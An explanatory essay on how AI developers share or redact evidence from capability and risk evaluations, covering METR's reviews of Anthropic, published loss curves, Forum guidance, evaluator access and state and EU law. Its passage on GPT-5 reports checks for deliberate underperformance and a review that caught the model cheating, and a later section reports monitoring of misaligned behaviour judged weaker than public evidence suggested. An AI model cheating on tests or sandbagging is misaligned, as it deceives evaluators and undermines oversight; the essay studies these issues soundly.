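In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the access. METR interviewed staff and saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, how much computing power went into each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

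In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. According to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers could not see most of the reasons for the conclusion.

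Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the redactions kept outsiders from arguing for a different one.

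A year earlier, OpenAI's redactions from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 had mattered much less, and none affected METR's conclusions. Sato, who worked on the evaluation, listed them as details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. A company protecting its research methods would probably redact more from an assessment of how it makes models, like the Anthropic one, than from an evaluation of a single model, though two assessments of two companies can't establish a pattern.

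Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It could have commercial reasons for this, safety reasons or both. If a redacted page explained how Anthropic's researchers got twice as many useful experiments from the same computers, a competitor could copy the method, catch up and take some of Anthropic's customers. But developers with weak safeguards could copy it too, and might build dangerous models sooner. Anthropic is openly worried about AI improving itself without human oversight, so it did not invent the safety concern to justify the redactions.

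According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted its analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from getting faster. A rival could use such an analysis to decide whether to spend more on computers or researchers. It could also help any developer remove a bottleneck that was giving safety work time to catch up.

The two motives lead to different behaviour only in whom a company will show the page to. A company worried solely about careless developers should be willing to show it to a careful competitor, while one worried about losing customers would not. Either might show it to METR, as Anthropic did. Whether Anthropic has offered any of this material to another Forum member is not public.

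One omission is hard to explain by either motive. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, where Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

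The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out a qualification. That qualification contained no research method, so neither a rival nor a reckless developer could have used it to speed up, but it did matter for judging risk. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company may sometimes leave out a caveat because the plain version sounds better, or because nobody thought the caveat important.

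### The perplexity figures

OpenAI and Anthropic were more forthcoming a few weeks later about a different secret. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/4 every time, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing at random between four options. If it improves to 1/2, its perplexity falls to 2. More generally, if the model gives the correct tokens in a text of N tokens the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, then

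log-perplexity = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N

Researchers also call this number the *loss*. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a shared metric for safety standards and published the company's own figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but considered shared safety measures urgent enough to outweigh that disadvantage.

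Competitors could learn a good deal from the figures OpenAI gave for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on part of its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity went from about 2% to about 14%. OpenAI also included an unreleased model that scored better than any model it was selling.

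OpenAI acknowledged that the test set behind the figures was small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which could be another problem.

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too. Anthropic's chief science officer did so on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan noted that AI companies rarely share this kind of data and presented Anthropic's curve as a response in kind. Anthropic had already shown METR pretraining measurements in confidence for METR's assessment. If those included the loss figures, Anthropic published data it had previously shown only to an evaluator, within weeks of a rival publishing first.

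Readers still can't tell which company has the better model, however. Each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Rivals can learn from a curve that they should take a company seriously, but not how to train a model like its own.

The figures also leave out reinforcement learning, the part of development closest to elicitation. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Lorica notes that if companies agreed to limit improvements in loss, they would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Their methods would then become even more valuable, and it would presumably be harder to get companies to disclose them.

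In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum suggested measuring perplexity on scientific or technical text during training, as an early sign of a model's abilities before ordinary benchmarks become useful. It gave no example values. Nineteen months later, OpenAI published 13 perplexity values on its own website, without needing any other company's approval.

### What six companies can agree to print

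Every company named on a joint text has to accept its wording, so a specific number can be dropped even if no company is hiding anything. Suppose a draft recommends ten attempts per task, and each of six companies independently has an 80% chance of accepting that number. All six will accept it only about 26% of the time. If the draft instead recommends "multiple attempts", and each company has a 99% chance of accepting that, all six will accept it about 94% of the time.

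Members can sensibly disagree about what threshold to set for the same test. The Forum's April 2025 report describes two kinds of safety framework. In one, a model that reaches a capability threshold must get particular safeguards. In the other, the developer adds safeguards and then carries out a second assessment to decide whether it can release the model. A company with a second assessment can use a sensitive first test, because it will have another chance to examine a false alarm. A company that must immediately add expensive safeguards may want stronger evidence before it acts.

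The Forum's account of the report fits this explanation. The Forum calls the report a "field-wide perspective" and says that it doesn't describe any single organisation's methods. It also says that any method that rigorously connects evidence to a conclusion about safety "may be equally valid". The Forum's March 2025 brief on biology tests records a disagreement over whether companies should publish elicitation details.

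No drafts, minutes or comments from members are public, so outsiders can't tell whether the text ever included a number, let alone who objected to it. The staff may have written general advice from the beginning because they expected members to reject anything more specific, or because they thought general advice would be more useful.

Drafting by consensus explains missing recommendations better than missing examples, because six companies that can't agree on one figure can still each publish their own. The Forum did much the same with its members' biology and cyber thresholds. It could also have listed each member's number of attempts and token limits, or given a range without naming companies. Members would first have had to disclose those figures, and in spring 2025 three of them weren't doing so even in their own reports.

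### The fear of setting a standard

A company might also object to publishing a number it agreed with, because plaintiffs could use it against the company in court. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and published industry guidance can help show what reasonable care involves. Suppose the Forum had recommended at least ten attempts per task. A member makes four, releases its model, and someone uses the model in an attack. The victims' lawyers would ask why the company had ignored advice it helped to write. A recommendation of "multiple evaluation runs" would help their case much less.

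Vague guidance gives companies only limited protection from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners hadn't adopted radios either, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to take a sensible precaution. A court could likewise find against an AI company that made four attempts at a test, even if the Forum had never mentioned a number.

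Fear of liability would explain why a company might publish how it ran its own tests without saying what others should do. Anthropic did this in its September 2026 report, disclosing that it made eight attempts at each of two biology tests but not recommending that number to other developers. The Forum's reminders that developers may adapt its advice would also be useful to a defence lawyer. But a careful scientist or a lawyer worried about antitrust might write the same reminders. Without the drafting record, there is no direct evidence that liability shaped the text.

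Not every member would want the guidance to stay vague. A company that already makes twenty attempts would benefit from a published minimum of ten, because it could show a court that it had done twice what its industry expected. A company that makes four would have the strongest reason to object, and under a consensus rule its objection alone may be enough to block the minimum.

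## What stays unshared, and other routes it could take

A company that won't let the Forum publish a number can still show its numbers to a rival, an outside evaluator or a government. The table lists six kinds of information and what each group receives, as far as public sources show. "Unknown" means a group may receive the item in confidence, but outsiders can't tell.

| | The public | Other Forum members | Outside evaluators | Governments |
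|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation settings and effort | For a few tests, such as Anthropic's on RNA design | Unknown beyond public reports | General assurances from OpenAI about GPT-5; otherwise mostly unknown | Partly due to the EU's regulator; otherwise unknown |
| Failed attempts at elicitation | Rarely | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Private test sets | Occasional redacted examples | Data on dual-use prompts; otherwise unknown | Partners who help build the tests | Unknown |
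| Full threat models | Outlines | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Numerical thresholds | Some of Anthropic's | Unknown beyond public reports | Unknown | Unknown |
| Evidence behind a judgement of low risk | Part of it, often redacted | Unknown beyond public reports | A good deal, in METR's reviews of Anthropic | Partly due to the EU's regulator; otherwise unknown |

The only item in the members' column that clearly goes beyond public reports is the test data the Forum developed for dual-use prompts, though members may be exchanging elicitation methods every week. Developers outside the Forum can count only on what the public gets, although the Forum hopes to extend its sharing to some of them.

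Failed attempts are the easiest item to overlook. Suppose Heron 3's testers tried 12 ways of raising its score on laboratory questions, and only one worked. A rival that knew about the other 11 could skip them. Knowing about failed attempts would also help an outsider judge a low score, which is much better evidence of a weak model after 12 serious attempts to raise it than after one.

### What the gaps cost

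Even an evaluator with unusual access can struggle to compare companies. METR measured Anthropic's progress using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from every developer.

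METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Under-elicitation could have made the earlier figures too low. To choose between the explanations, a reader would need to know how each company ran its older tests and how much it trained its models to do well on them.

Missing detail can also make companies repeat each other's work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, often talks to researchers who read rival companies' system cards and risk reports for practical ideas. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she explains that companies learn about each other's methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is so hard socially and legally. Those documents usually lack the detail another company would need to copy a method.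 She adds that people have tried sharing evidence privately between companies and found it very difficult, though she doesn't name the Forum.

This is some of the best public evidence on how much information is shared through private channels, but it is one person's account. Cotra is also arguing for METR's public investigations, and her examples are alignment training and monitoring, not capability tests.

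Nobody has published an estimate of the duplicated work. For a sense of scale, the fictional company in the STREAM standard's sample answer had six researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation, or 48 researcher-weeks. If all six Forum members did the same work separately, they would spend 288 researcher-weeks, and sharing could save up to 240. Some duplication would still be useful because a second team may catch the first team's mistakes, but only if the teams compare results.

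A low score can mean that a model is weak or that the test failed to show what it can do. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR had to consider whether the model might be doing badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an automated review of the model's written reasoning helped the evaluators conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The same review caught the model cheating in many cases. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the scores weren't misleading. Both the review and the checklist relied on information that the scores don't contain.

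A test can also be too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. It couldn't establish one, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR based that judgement partly on past trends and on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic that the public can't examine in full.

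### The examples missing from Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how withheld evidence can change a reader's view. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic used a chain of eight claims to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. One was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others relied partly on monitoring by automated systems, which examine what models have done inside the company and flag suspicious behaviour.

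METR reviewed the internal version of the misalignment section in Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

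The internal version included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read the whole public version could therefore have been too confident in one of the company's main safeguards.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and it did neither. The public therefore learned that the examples existed and which conclusion they supported, but not what they were. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report, so they couldn't investigate whether the examples were typical. The case concerns monitoring, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's capability tests would look worse with the private details included. But it shows that readers can't assume a redaction leaves the overall impression unchanged.

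Outside reviewers also catch ordinary errors. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no", and criticised the survey's sample size and wording. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

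### Outside evaluators

In its August 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum describes three jobs for outside assessors. They can confirm a company's own tests, run different tests, or supply expertise the company lacks.

Confirmation depends most on the missing detail. To repeat a test, an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, "from exact prompts to scoring rubrics". The Forum admits that this is often difficult. It suggests concentrating on surprising results and those close to a threshold, which would be a sensible use of limited time. Heron 2's eight-point gap from the virologists, for example, would be worth confirming.

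The Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", but it doesn't say what that minimum is. A company could decide that an assessor needs every prompt and token limit, or only a summary. The Forum says perfect replication may be impossible where disclosing methods would reveal sensitive information or intellectual property. It also says a lack of technical standards makes different assessors' results hard to compare, and it lists clearer rules on access as future work.

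A more definite scheme followed in January 2026. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the company's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send requests and read the answers | Brief statements, including about elicitation techniques and conflicting results |
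| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internal data and train the model further | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals |
| AL3, white-box | See and change the model's internal workings | Full reports with methods, thresholds and results, plus transcripts of red teaming |

At the first level, Heron 3's developer would only have to tell an evaluator that it had used extra training and checking software. At the second, it would describe its method and say how many questions it had used. The evaluator could count on seeing the complete test report and the design of the checking software only at the third level.

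Giving evaluators more access creates more risk for companies. An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each token may be able to infer parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a danger to intellectual property, though it could also spread good testing practice. They think companies can manage the risks with temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and rooms where evaluators read documents on site.

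Outside evaluators can also be short of time. They had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build their own scaffolding or rerun failures, so their elicitation may be shallow, as it can be in internal tests.

Anthropic has since gone well beyond this. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, it said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, so it would show evaluators the evidence and let them publish reasoned conclusions. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working with Anthropic as evaluators.

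Under the arrangement, six METR staff get company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). For its assessment of research speed that autumn, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews, and METR took no payment.

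Readers haven't gained more access just because evaluators have. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, the evaluators could state that the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. By November, METR had to report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Evaluators may be able to publish less of what they see when the material is more sensitive.

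Readers then have to trust the evaluator, and some don't. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published criticisms are evidence that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic, but they don't answer the point about authority, since METR's access still depends on the company's consent.

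### Government institutes

The main government testers are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, in the US and AISI in the UK. Both rely on voluntary cooperation. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it worked with AISI to test models from both companies and published the findings.

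Governments can bring expertise that companies lack, especially classified knowledge about weapons. Like METR, they have no competing models to sell.

But an institute that runs its own tests learns what its own staff can get out of a model, not necessarily how the company got a different score. If AISI measured 55% on Heron 3's laboratory questions and the company had measured 71%, AISI would need the company's settings to explain the gap. The public descriptions of the agreements don't establish whether companies must share those settings. AISI was also among the evaluators that had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

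### Legal duties

EU law has the most demanding requirements on elicitation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Five of the Forum's six members signed it, and Meta declined.

Signatories must try to avoid under-elicitation, and their efforts should match what realistic attackers could do. For each model that poses systemic risk, they must send the European Commission's AI Office a report that describes their evaluations and includes a few randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. These examples would help with one of the weakest points in the 2025 model reports, the lack of example questions. However, the public may get only a summary of the report, with sensitive material removed.

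The Code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word, although Charnock and colleagues believe their three levels correspond to the standards it mentions. It is clearer about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so an evaluator who gets one week has about a quarter of that.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more public disclosure but less detail. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company could meet these requirements without disclosing the token limits or number of attempts in its tests.

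SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and information that could endanger public safety or security. They must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Developers also send summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally to California's emergency services office, but not to the public.

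New York came closest to requiring repeatable tests. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to keep records detailed enough for a third party to replicate their testing. Companies would have had to record the prompts, attempts and scoring rules, even if they never published them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. That law has no equivalent rule on replication, so New York's may never take effect. The revised act, due to take effect in January 2027, relies on published frameworks and on reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

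None of these laws sets a standard number of attempts or a computing budget. They mostly specify who must receive an account of the testing, and they let companies choose the tests.

### The planned standards body

A body that set testing standards could supply what the laws leave out. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan, citing reporting by The Information, the companies first wanted federal oversight, but decided to go ahead without the government after a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. By late September 2026, their working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive.

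The reported plan covers testing standards, incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors. This gives the new body a reason to be more specific than the Forum. An instruction to make "multiple attempts" gives an auditor little to check, but an auditor can easily check whether a company made ten attempts, or whether it kept raising the token limit until the score stopped improving.

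Agreement might also be easier with fewer companies. If each has an 80% chance of accepting a particular number, the chance that all of them accept it is about 51% for three companies and 26% for six. That advantage would shrink as more companies joined, unless the body let a majority decide. A binding minimum would carry more antitrust risk than the Forum's optional advice, whether or not Congress creates an exemption.

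Even so, the September reports describe no draft standard, and the companies may settle for general principles again. FINRA, the organization they want to imitate, has powers that a voluntary group would lack. American law requires most brokerage firms to join it, the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it, and it can fine or expel members. An AI company that disliked a testing rule could leave a voluntary body.

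The companies would also have to decide who sees the audits. If an auditor checked Heron 3's prompts and token limits but published only a passing result, the public would know that somebody had examined the test, but would have less detail to check than Anthropic's account of its RNA test provides.
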